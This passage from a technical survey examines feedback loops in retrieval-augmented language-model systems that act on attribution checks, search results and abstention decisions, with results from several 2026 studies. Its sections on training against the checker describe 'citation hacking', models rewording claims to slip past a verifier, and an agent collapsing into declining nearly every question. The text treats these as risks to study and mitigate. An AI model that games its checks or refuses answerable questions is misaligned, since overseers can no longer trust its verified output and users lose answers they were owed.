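If the attribution check had wrongly marked the overseas claim as supported in this run, the system would have skipped the search and kept "mostly overseas" in the answer. Because the loop acts on the checker's verdicts, it can correct mistakes in the draft, but it can also pass the checker's own mistakes on to the user.

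### Filters, pipelines, agents and loops

Critics could object that "control loop" is just a new name for an agent or a pipeline. Such terms do warrant some caution. Willison, in *Building effective agents*, complains that "agent" has many definitions and that most people who use it assume everyone shares theirs.

Anthropic distinguishes workflows, in which code written in advance determines the path, from agents, in which the model directs its own process. Many developers call this kind of workflow a pipeline. The criteria for a loop concern what the choice of the next step depends on, regardless of whether code or the model makes it.

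| Arrangement | What determines the next step | What happens to an unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | A fixed rule applied to the finished answer | The filter blocks the answer or lets it through |
| Pipeline | A sequence written by the developer | Whatever the sequence prescribes, which may be nothing |
| Agent | The model | Whatever the model chooses |
| Control loop | Verdicts on the draft | The system repairs it and checks again, or withholds it |

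These categories overlap. Zhou and colleagues' software follows paths written in advance, so it is both a workflow and a loop. An agent that reads a record of verdicts and acts on them can also be a loop. An agent that searches, reads ten pages and writes an unchecked answer is not a loop, although *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* would call it closed-loop because the search results return to the model.

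A control loop is therefore a property that some pipelines and some agents have, and the objection is right that it isn't a new kind of software. The reversal test can detect this property, which can't be inferred from whether a system is called a pipeline or an agent.

The test gets harder to apply when control moves inside a model. *OpenFC* (2026) observes that earlier fact-checkers spread control across several prompted components, surrounding code and explicit rules. It trains one small model to decide how to reason, what to search for, which sources to inspect and when to stop. Cai and colleagues consider a stronger version, in which models trained by reinforcement learning do so much of the checking themselves that outside control becomes largely optional. They point out that a model's visible reasoning doesn't reveal how it reached its decision. A developer could edit a verdict in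 that text, but the model might be relying on something else.

### The case for separate features

Separate features have advantages. One can break without stopping the others, engineers can test each on its own, and it is clearer who has to fix a fault.

A loop does let faults spread, as the wrong verdict on the overseas claim shows. But separate features don't necessarily fail independently. If the same model writes the answer, picks the citations and decides whether to decline, one false belief can affect all three. Cai and colleagues give a formula for how much correlation reduces the value of repeated samples:

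effective number = K / (1 + (K − 1) × ρ)

Here K is the number of samples and ρ is the correlation between them. Five samples with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7 independent ones. The formula is exact only for averages, but it gives a rough idea of how little five similar checkers might improve on one. Connecting the checkers doesn't remove the correlation, so a loop also needs checks of different kinds.

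Testing provides a better argument for keeping the checks separate. Pavlíček and colleagues describe a fact-checker that had to judge the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. It retrieved a sentence stating the opposite and correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the evidence refuted the claim, but it entered "supported" in the verdict field. A validation rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information" because there was no supporting passage. The final answer was wrong even though the search had found the right evidence.

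A score for the whole system would count this as one error without showing where it arose. Pavlíček and colleagues could trace it because they had saved the evidence and the verdict at each stage. With one search per claim and small collections of relevant evidence, the system wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims. In 33 of those cases it already had the complete evidence, so more searching would have been the wrong fix. The model itself abstained in 15 of the 33, and the validation rules overrode it in the other 18. A loop's shared record lets the developer test each stage separately, but the developer still has to test the whole system, since changing one part can change how often the others run.

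Responsibility can also become unclear when a search company, a model developer and a software team each supply part of a loop. Someone has to be responsible for the controller and its prices. But even with separate features, someone has to decide what happens when a source doesn't support an answer. With Bedrock's Automated Reasoning checks, for example, AWS returns the findings and leaves that decision to the application. Teams can still maintain their own components inside a loop, as long as they agree on the format of the record and one team is responsible for the final decision.

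### What carries over from control theory

As in any feedback system, a controller can correct only what its sensors measure, so a loop that checks citations and arithmetic won't detect that the model has answered the wrong question. Delay also matters, because an agent may write more text that relies on a mistake before it receives the correction. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* defines control lag as the number of steps between detecting a problem and getting a correction to the model.

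Control loops can also oscillate, as when a badly set thermostat keeps overheating and then overcooling a room. Sahay and colleagues warn that poor settings can cause this in COMPASS. Factual checks could oscillate too. Suppose the strict attribution checker rejects "25%" and the model replaces it with "20 million". A relevance checker then rejects "20 million" because the user asked for a percentage, and the model goes back to "25%".

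The mathematics of stability is mostly an analogy so far. Cai and colleagues write the error after one step as

e(t+1) = J(t) × e(t) + ε(t)

where e is the distance from the correct state, J is the effect of a step on the existing error, and ε is the new error it adds. If every step halves the existing error and adds at most 0.1, the error eventually settles at 0.2 or below. If every step multiplies the existing error by 1.2, it can grow without limit. Engineers can measure these quantities for a heating system. Cai and colleagues present the equation only as a way of thinking, because a model's reasoning isn't a set of numbers with a known distance from the truth.

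A loop could minimise the number of unsupported claims, but an empty answer would then score best. The scoring must therefore reward correct answers as well as penalise errors. The expected-score calculations still apply, although their results are only as reliable as the confidence estimates.

*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists more complete guarantees of stability and performance as a next step, and Sahay and colleagues also leave stability guarantees to future work. Until such guarantees exist, developers have to rely on a fixed limit on the number of rounds, which ensures that a loop ends but not that its answer is correct.

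## What happens when the checks are connected

Connecting a check to the system's next step has improved results in some tests and only raised costs in others. Most of the gains came from systems that responded to a failed check by finding better evidence or withholding an answer.

### Early loops and their successors

RARR (2022) took a finished answer, wrote questions about it, searched for evidence and edited the statements that the evidence contradicted. CRITIC (2023) sent a draft to outside tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and had the model revise it using the results. Self-RAG (2023) trained the model itself to judge whether it needed to search, whether a passage was relevant and whether the passage supported its answer. Corrective RAG (2024) used a separate evaluator, which graded the retrieved passages and triggered another search if they were poor.

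Newer systems use the same parts but differ in how they choose the next step. *Retrieval–Reasoning Processes for Multi-hop Question Answering* (2026) distinguishes controllers that follow fixed rules, those that learn a policy in training, and those that search over possible steps.

*BELIEFRAG* (Pu, 2026) tested a mostly rule-based controller. After each search, a verifier estimates how well the passages support a complete answer, how much is missing and whether the passages conflict. The controller uses these estimates to predict the chance that the model would now answer correctly. If the passages conflict or look unreliable, it removes the bad ones and searches for replacements. Otherwise, it answers if the predicted chance is at least 50%. If the chance is lower, it searches again only when another search has at least a 10% chance of making the question answerable. When further searching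 isn't worthwhile, it gives its best answer or abstains.

Every method that used search was limited to three searches, six actions and 12,000 tokens per question. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b answered 100 questions from each of six sets. Each score below is an average of Pu's results for one type of question and measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1.

| Method | Questions that combine several facts | Simple factual questions | Tokens per question |
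|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.319 | 0.496 | 100 |
| One search | 0.554 | 0.473 | 2,820 |
| Adaptive-RAG, which picks a search plan at the start | 0.577 | 0.500 | 3,590 |
| Corrective RAG | 0.577 | 0.529 | 4,970 |
| Fixed rounds of search | 0.573 | 0.537 | 6,350 |
| BeliefRAG | 0.621 | 0.522 | 3,890 |

BeliefRAG did best on the questions that combine several facts, and used 39% fewer tokens than the fixed rounds. It did slightly worse than the fixed rounds on simple questions. Differences of one or two hundredths could easily be chance with so few questions, but BeliefRAG had a similar overall advantage with a second model, Qwen3-32B.

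Pu also tested the controller with parts removed. Accuracy on the harder questions fell from 0.680 with the full system to 0.630 without verification. It was also 0.630 when the system deleted weak passages without replacing them, so detecting bad evidence helped only if the system then looked for better evidence.

Another test shuffled the predicted chances of being right among comparable cases. Accuracy fell from 0.685 to 0.650, and the average number of searches rose from 1.48 to 1.81. Like reversing a verdict, this shows that the prediction affected what the system did. It also shows that the system did better when each case kept its own prediction. The tests don't measure how well BeliefRAG abstains, because the scoring gives no credit for declining to answer.

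### When another search has nothing to add

Pavlíček and colleagues found no such benefit in fact-checking. They used a 9-billion-parameter model to judge 293 claims from FEVER 2.0, which contains claims written to be difficult, and AVeriTeC, which contains real-world claims. They compared a single search with several controllers. The "gate" checks whether the evidence is sufficient and can request follow-up searches. The "ledger" plans a list of questions first. The "dependency controller" uses each answer to write the next query, and the "tool agent" chooses its own searches.

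| Method | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 81.0% | 74.2% | 65.0% | 1.0–1.1 |
| Gate | 81.0% | 68.8% | 65.0% | 2.1–2.5 |
| Ledger | 81.0% | 69.9% | 64.0% | 4.4–4.6 |
| Tool agent | 80.0% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 4.3–7.2 |
| Dependency controller | 67.0% | 51.6% | 45.0% | 7.9–9.8 |

These results come from small collections of relevant evidence. The first search returned complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, so later searches could add almost nothing. With the gate and the ledger together, 22 verdicts changed between correct and incorrect, but for 21 of them the judge had received exactly the same request as after a single search, so those 21 changes were random variation. The dependency controller often failed to finish within its limits.

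The accuracy of the single search fell by 17 to 29 percentage points when it had to search the full collections. The controllers now found different evidence, but none recovered the loss. In a later run on a more stable set-up, the gate gained one to four points.

The difference from Pu's results may come from the tasks. A question that combines several facts often needs a second search that depends on what the first one found, but many FEVER claims don't. Pavlíček and colleagues also used a much smaller model, which may have written worse follow-up queries.

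### Turning failed claims into searches

*RH-RAG* (Singh, 2026) applies a loop to long documents. It is for organisations that can't send confidential reports to a cloud service and have to run small models on their own machines. It plans a document, then writes it one section at a time.

After each section, a language model splits the text into claims, and the system retrieves five passages for each claim. A separate classifier decides whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or do neither. If the passages support at least 80% of the claims, the system accepts the section. Otherwise it turns the failed claims into search queries, fetches new passages and has a model revise the failing sentences. If the evidence is still insufficient, the model is instructed to remove or weaken the claim. Each section can go through up to three rounds of revision.

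The test used 170 requests about 60 books, financial reports and court cases. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B on SummaC and AlignScore, two automatic measures of how well the source supports the text.

| System | Books | Financial reports | Court cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler retrieval, with no planning or checker | 46.3 / 71.3 | 43.2 / 73.1 | 44.7 / 72.6 |
| RH-RAG without its checker | 41.7 / 73.3 | 42.8 / 74.2 | 41.4 / 73.7 |
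| Full RH-RAG | 47.6 / 76.7 | 48.7 / 78.5 | 47.5 / 78.3 |

Without the checker, RH-RAG scored lower on SummaC than the simpler system for all three kinds of document, so the checking loop accounts for the whole gain on that measure.

However, both measures resemble the checker, since they also use a trained model to test whether a source supports a text. Revising a document until it passes one such model's check will probably raise its score with another, even if the document becomes no more accurate. Removing the checker also removes the extra searches and revisions, so a comparison would need to give both versions the same number of each to isolate the value of the verdicts.

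In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval*, Haque, Mehdi and colleagues (2026) tested a system that uses the results of its checks to decide whether to answer, search further or give up. The system first answers from memory, splits the answer into claims and scores them. If the score is below a threshold, such as 70, it searches trusted sources on the subject, writes a new answer and checks that answer's claims against what it found. If the new answer also fails, the system searches the open web. If that fails too, it returns an apology instead of an answer.

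A language model judge compared this system's replies with plain answers from Llama 3.1 8B, the model the system uses, on 586 questions. It preferred the system's reply on 62.3% of them and the plain answer on 11%, and the rest were ties. The comparison doesn't show whether the checks helped, because the plain model also had no search. Between 14% and 33% of the claims in the system's factual answers still lacked support in the retrieved documents, depending on the question set.

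The system also had trouble with false premises. When asked about Lionel Messi winning a second World Cup, it found pages about his 2022 win and confirmed that he had won a second time. The pages were real and relevant, but Messi had won only once. Haque and colleagues recommend checking whether a question is answerable before searching.

### Combining an instruction with a gate

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combined two ways of making a model abstain. One is an instruction to decline when the evidence is insufficient. The other is a gate, a program outside the model that blocks an answer if its support deficit is above 0.55. The support deficit is

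S = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

A is the share of three sampled answers that agree. P measures how similar the answer stays when the question is rephrased. C is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied text, which is a crude attribution check. The combined system withholds an answer if the model declines or the gate blocks it.

The main test had 50 items, ten of each of five kinds: answerable questions, unanswerable questions, questions with conflicting sources, questions with related text that lacked the answer, and unanswerable questions worded to press the model to reply. Three models were each tested on every item in four set-ups, for a total of 600 trials. The table shows how often each set-up gave an answer that counted as a hallucination.

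| Set-up | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 38% | 30% |
| Gate only | 24% | 20% | 18% |
| Instruction only | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 4% | 0% | 0% |

The gate failed mainly on conflicting sources, where it let GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answer seven of the ten questions. The models picked one source and kept repeating its answer in words from the text, so all three signals looked good. Hintsanen's lowest reported values for these cases are 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26, which give a support deficit of about 0.54, just under the limit. The instruction worked better, probably because a model that reads both sources can detect the conflict.

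But the instruction also made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini decline one of the ten answerable questions, while the gate let all ten answers through. Despite the instruction, GPT-3.5-turbo declined only 62 of 100 questions that came with no supporting text, while the gate blocked every answer. However, that test counted even correct answers as failures, so a program that blocked everything would have scored perfectly.

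A system that abstains when either part does can catch missed abstentions but can't undo unnecessary ones. The combination did exactly as well as the instruction alone for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and better on one item out of 50 for GPT-3.5-turbo. The two stronger models reached zero hallucination in the main test with the instruction alone, although Hintsanen concludes that getting close to zero required both parts.

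The test is too small to measure rare errors. One unnecessary refusal in ten questions is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 45%, and no hallucinations in 50 items is compatible with a rate of up to about 7%. Hintsanen wrote the items to separate the five cases, so the averages don't predict results in ordinary use. The combined system needs about 22 model calls per question, and the study didn't test other ways of using those calls.

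### Teaching a search agent when to give up

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, connected search and abstention during training. Search agents usually learn from a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, which encourages guessing. The new method, AWA-RL, adds a reward for abstaining that varies by question:

reward = 1 − p^γ − adjustment

Here p is the share of attempts at the question that the agent got right before this stage of training, with a minimum of 0.05. The "courage" factor γ is between 0 and 1. A lower γ reduces the reward for abstaining, which encourages the agent to keep trying.

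At the best setting, γ = 0.2, the unadjusted reward for abstaining is about 0.02 on a question the agent usually gets right (p = 0.9), 0.13 when p is 0.5, and 0.45 when p is 0.05. The agent should answer if its chance of being right is higher than this reward. On a question it normally gets right half the time, it should abstain only if its search leaves it with less than a 13% chance of being right.

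The reward for abstaining falls when the agent abstains more often than the formula predicts and rises when it abstains less often, which keeps the agent from abstaining almost always or almost never.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 examples from a stronger model before applying the rewards. The table shows average results on three sets of multi-step questions.

| Reward for abstaining | Accuracy | Share declined | Precision |
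|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8% | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| Varies, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |
| Varies, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 38.3% | 73.8% |

The varying reward at γ = 0.2 raised precision by about ten percentage points and lowered accuracy by about two, compared with no reward for abstaining. Per 1,000 questions, that is about 157 fewer wrong answers and 23 fewer correct ones. The varying reward also gave higher accuracy and precision than the fixed reward of 0.2. The gain is probably slightly overstated because Zhang and colleagues highlight the best of several settings. They also tested only one small model.

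A fixed reward for abstaining failed when the agent hadn't first learned from examples. Even with a reward of only 0.05, the agent declined 99.9% of questions. The training method probably explains why so small a reward had this effect. It compares 16 attempts at the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If 15 attempts are wrong and one abstains, the abstention scores highest whether it earns 0.05 or 0.5. An agent that is almost always wrong can therefore learn to abstain before it learns to search.

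AWA-RL avoided this collapse. Without the initial examples, it reached 45.9% accuracy and 59.1% precision at γ = 0.2, compared with 49.3% accuracy and 50.0% precision when abstaining earned no reward.

### No tested system with all three parts

No one seems to have published a test of a system that combines attribution checks, execution checks and abstention in one loop. Several systems combine two of them. For example, *A2RAG* (2026) abstains before searching if its documents probably don't cover the question. It also checks each answer and retries if the evidence is off-topic, a claim lacks support or the answer is incomplete. It usually allows two or three rounds.

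| System | Checks support in documents | Runs code or tests | Can withhold claims or answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RH-RAG | Yes | No | Yes, by removing claims |
| Tiered retrieval | Yes | No | Yes |
| BeliefRAG | Yes, before answering | No | Yes |
| *A2RAG* | Yes | No | Yes |
| Controller by Yuan and colleagues | Yes, as one signal | Yes, as one signal | No |

Comparisons at equal resource use are also scarce. Pu gave every search method the same limits, but some methods used more of their allowance than others. The closest match in usage is between BeliefRAG and Adaptive-RAG. BeliefRAG used about 8% more tokens and had an average score of 0.572, compared with 0.538 for Adaptive-RAG. This is reasonable evidence for a controller that manages search, but it doesn't show what execution checks would add.

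### Repeated attempts and checker errors

A loop gives an unsupported claim several chances to pass the checker. If the checker wrongly passes 10% of unsupported claims, the chance that it passes at least one of five independent attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

| Unsupported claims passed in one check | Chance after three attempts | Chance after five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 10% |
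| 10% | 27% | 41% |
| 33% | 70% | 86% |

The last row uses the error rate of two commercial models inside GauntletScore, the fact-checking system described earlier. The table's figures are calculated rather than measured in a working loop, and they assume that attempts are independent, which is rarely true in practice. Sending the same sentence and evidence to the same checker usually gives the same verdict, so repeating it adds little risk. If the model receives the checker's reason for rejecting a claim and rewords the claim to avoid that objection, the risk could be higher than the table shows.

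The simplest remedy is to limit the number of attempts. A developer could also allow a claim to be rechecked only after the system has found new evidence or removed part of the claim. Or a different checker could test the final version once, and the system could withhold the claim if it fails. If that checker also passes 10% of unsupported claims, and its errors are independent of the first checker's, the 41% falls to about 4%. None of the studies above tested these remedies against repeated attempts.

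New evidence isn't a complete safeguard. In the Minecraft test described earlier, models abstained less often after further rounds of retrieval than after one. The checker can also wrongly count a new passage as support for an answer.

### Errors that the writer and checker share

The 4% calculation is wrong if both checkers tend to miss the same claims. In the tiered system, Llama 3.1 8B writes the first answer and also helps decide whether it needs a search. If the model has learned a falsehood, it may state that falsehood and then approve it. RH-RAG uses a separate classifier for its verdicts, which should reduce this problem. However, its language model still selects the claims the classifier checks.

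Using another model doesn't remove every shared weakness. Pavlíček and colleagues gave identical evidence to ten judges from eight model families. Every judge sometimes withheld a verdict or gave one that the system's rules overturned. The test didn't measure whether the judges made the same mistakes on the same claims, which a developer would need to know when choosing a second checker.

The writer and the checker may also trust the same bad source. When Pu supplied passages with false information, BeliefRAG's search for replacement evidence helped, but it often didn't lead to the right answer. BeliefRAG repeated the false answer on 25% of questions, compared with 35–41% for the other methods, and gave the true answer on only 30%. Using different kinds of checks remains a better safeguard than using several similar judges.

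### Training against the checker

A model can learn to satisfy a checker without becoming more accurate. Zhang and colleagues faced this risk because they also rewarded their agent for its citations. A judge model scored whether the cited documents contained every fact needed for the answer. An agent could maximise that score by citing everything it had retrieved, which they call "citation hacking", so they subtracted points for irrelevant citations.

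The combined reward gave a weight of 3 to covering the necessary facts, 2 to the final answer or abstention, and −1 to irrelevant citations. The main comparisons varied the reward for abstaining, not the citation penalty, so they don't show how well the penalty worked. The penalty also depends on the judge. If the judge accepts a misleading document that looks relevant, training can reinforce that mistake over thousands of examples.

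A similar problem can arise without training. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer questions about videos and cite the moments that supported each fact. Handling the reasoning and the citations separately raised the citation score by an average of 9.6 points but often made answers to complex questions less accurate, which a developer tracking only the citation score would have missed.

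The usual remedy is to keep some tests out of the loop. A developer can train against one checker, then measure the result with another checker, reference answers and human review. RH-RAG's two measures are too similar to its checker to work well as separate tests.

A judge that agrees with human scores on average may be good enough to compare systems but too unreliable to decide what happens to a single claim. The automatic scoring in Wan and colleagues had a correlation of 0.84 with human scores, averaged over its steps, but the best judge scored only 73.1 out of 100 for identifying which citations supported a fact.

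### False alarms

False alarms cost more in a loop because the system acts on them. RH-RAG's 80% rule limits the damage. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 11% of supported claims, as the two commercial models inside GauntletScore did. A section with ten supported claims would pass the 80% rule about 91% of the time, compared with 31% under the strict rule discussed earlier. If the checker also misses a third of unsupported claims, a section with nine supported claims and one unsupported claim would still pass about 80% of the time. (Both calculations assume that the errors are independent.)

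When Singh raised the threshold from 80% to 90%, the classifier rejected some valid claims about court cases because the retrieved passages lacked the same legal terms. The extra revisions sometimes made the text less fluent without making it more accurate. Singh suggests using different thresholds for different kinds of document.

Pavlíček and colleagues measured the harm more directly. On the AVeriTeC claims, the validation rules described earlier lowered their system's accuracy from 71% to 65%, below the 66% it would have scored by always answering "refuted". The rules could correct a verdict only if the right answer was "not enough information", as it was for seven of the 100 claims.

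One remedy is to count how many correct and incorrect verdicts each rule changes, and drop any rule that does more harm than good. Another is to let the system reconsider a decision to abstain. *MemMend* (2026), which answers questions from stored records, saves its earlier answer when a later review proposes abstaining. It can restore that answer only if an independent check finds support for it. This can recover a wrongly rejected answer, but it can also let an unsupported one through.

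### Delay and cost

Checks that run one after another make the user wait, and Hintsanen's 22 calls per question would be too many for most casual conversations. The tiered system saves time by stopping early when its first answer has a high confidence score. It skipped the search for 20% of one set of general questions, which included creative and procedural tasks. This approach depends on a reliable confidence score, because a wrong answer with a high score will skip the search that might have corrected it.

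BeliefRAG shows that a controller can cost less than a fixed schedule of searches, but the fact-checking controllers cost two to nine times as much as a single search and gained almost nothing. The difference depends partly on what the developer would otherwise run. A loop can save money by replacing three automatic searches, but there is little to save when one search is usually enough.

Some checks can run while the model is still writing, as Elimelech and colleagues' equation checker does. Attribution checks are harder to run this way, because the system may need to finish a claim and find a source passage before it can compare the two.
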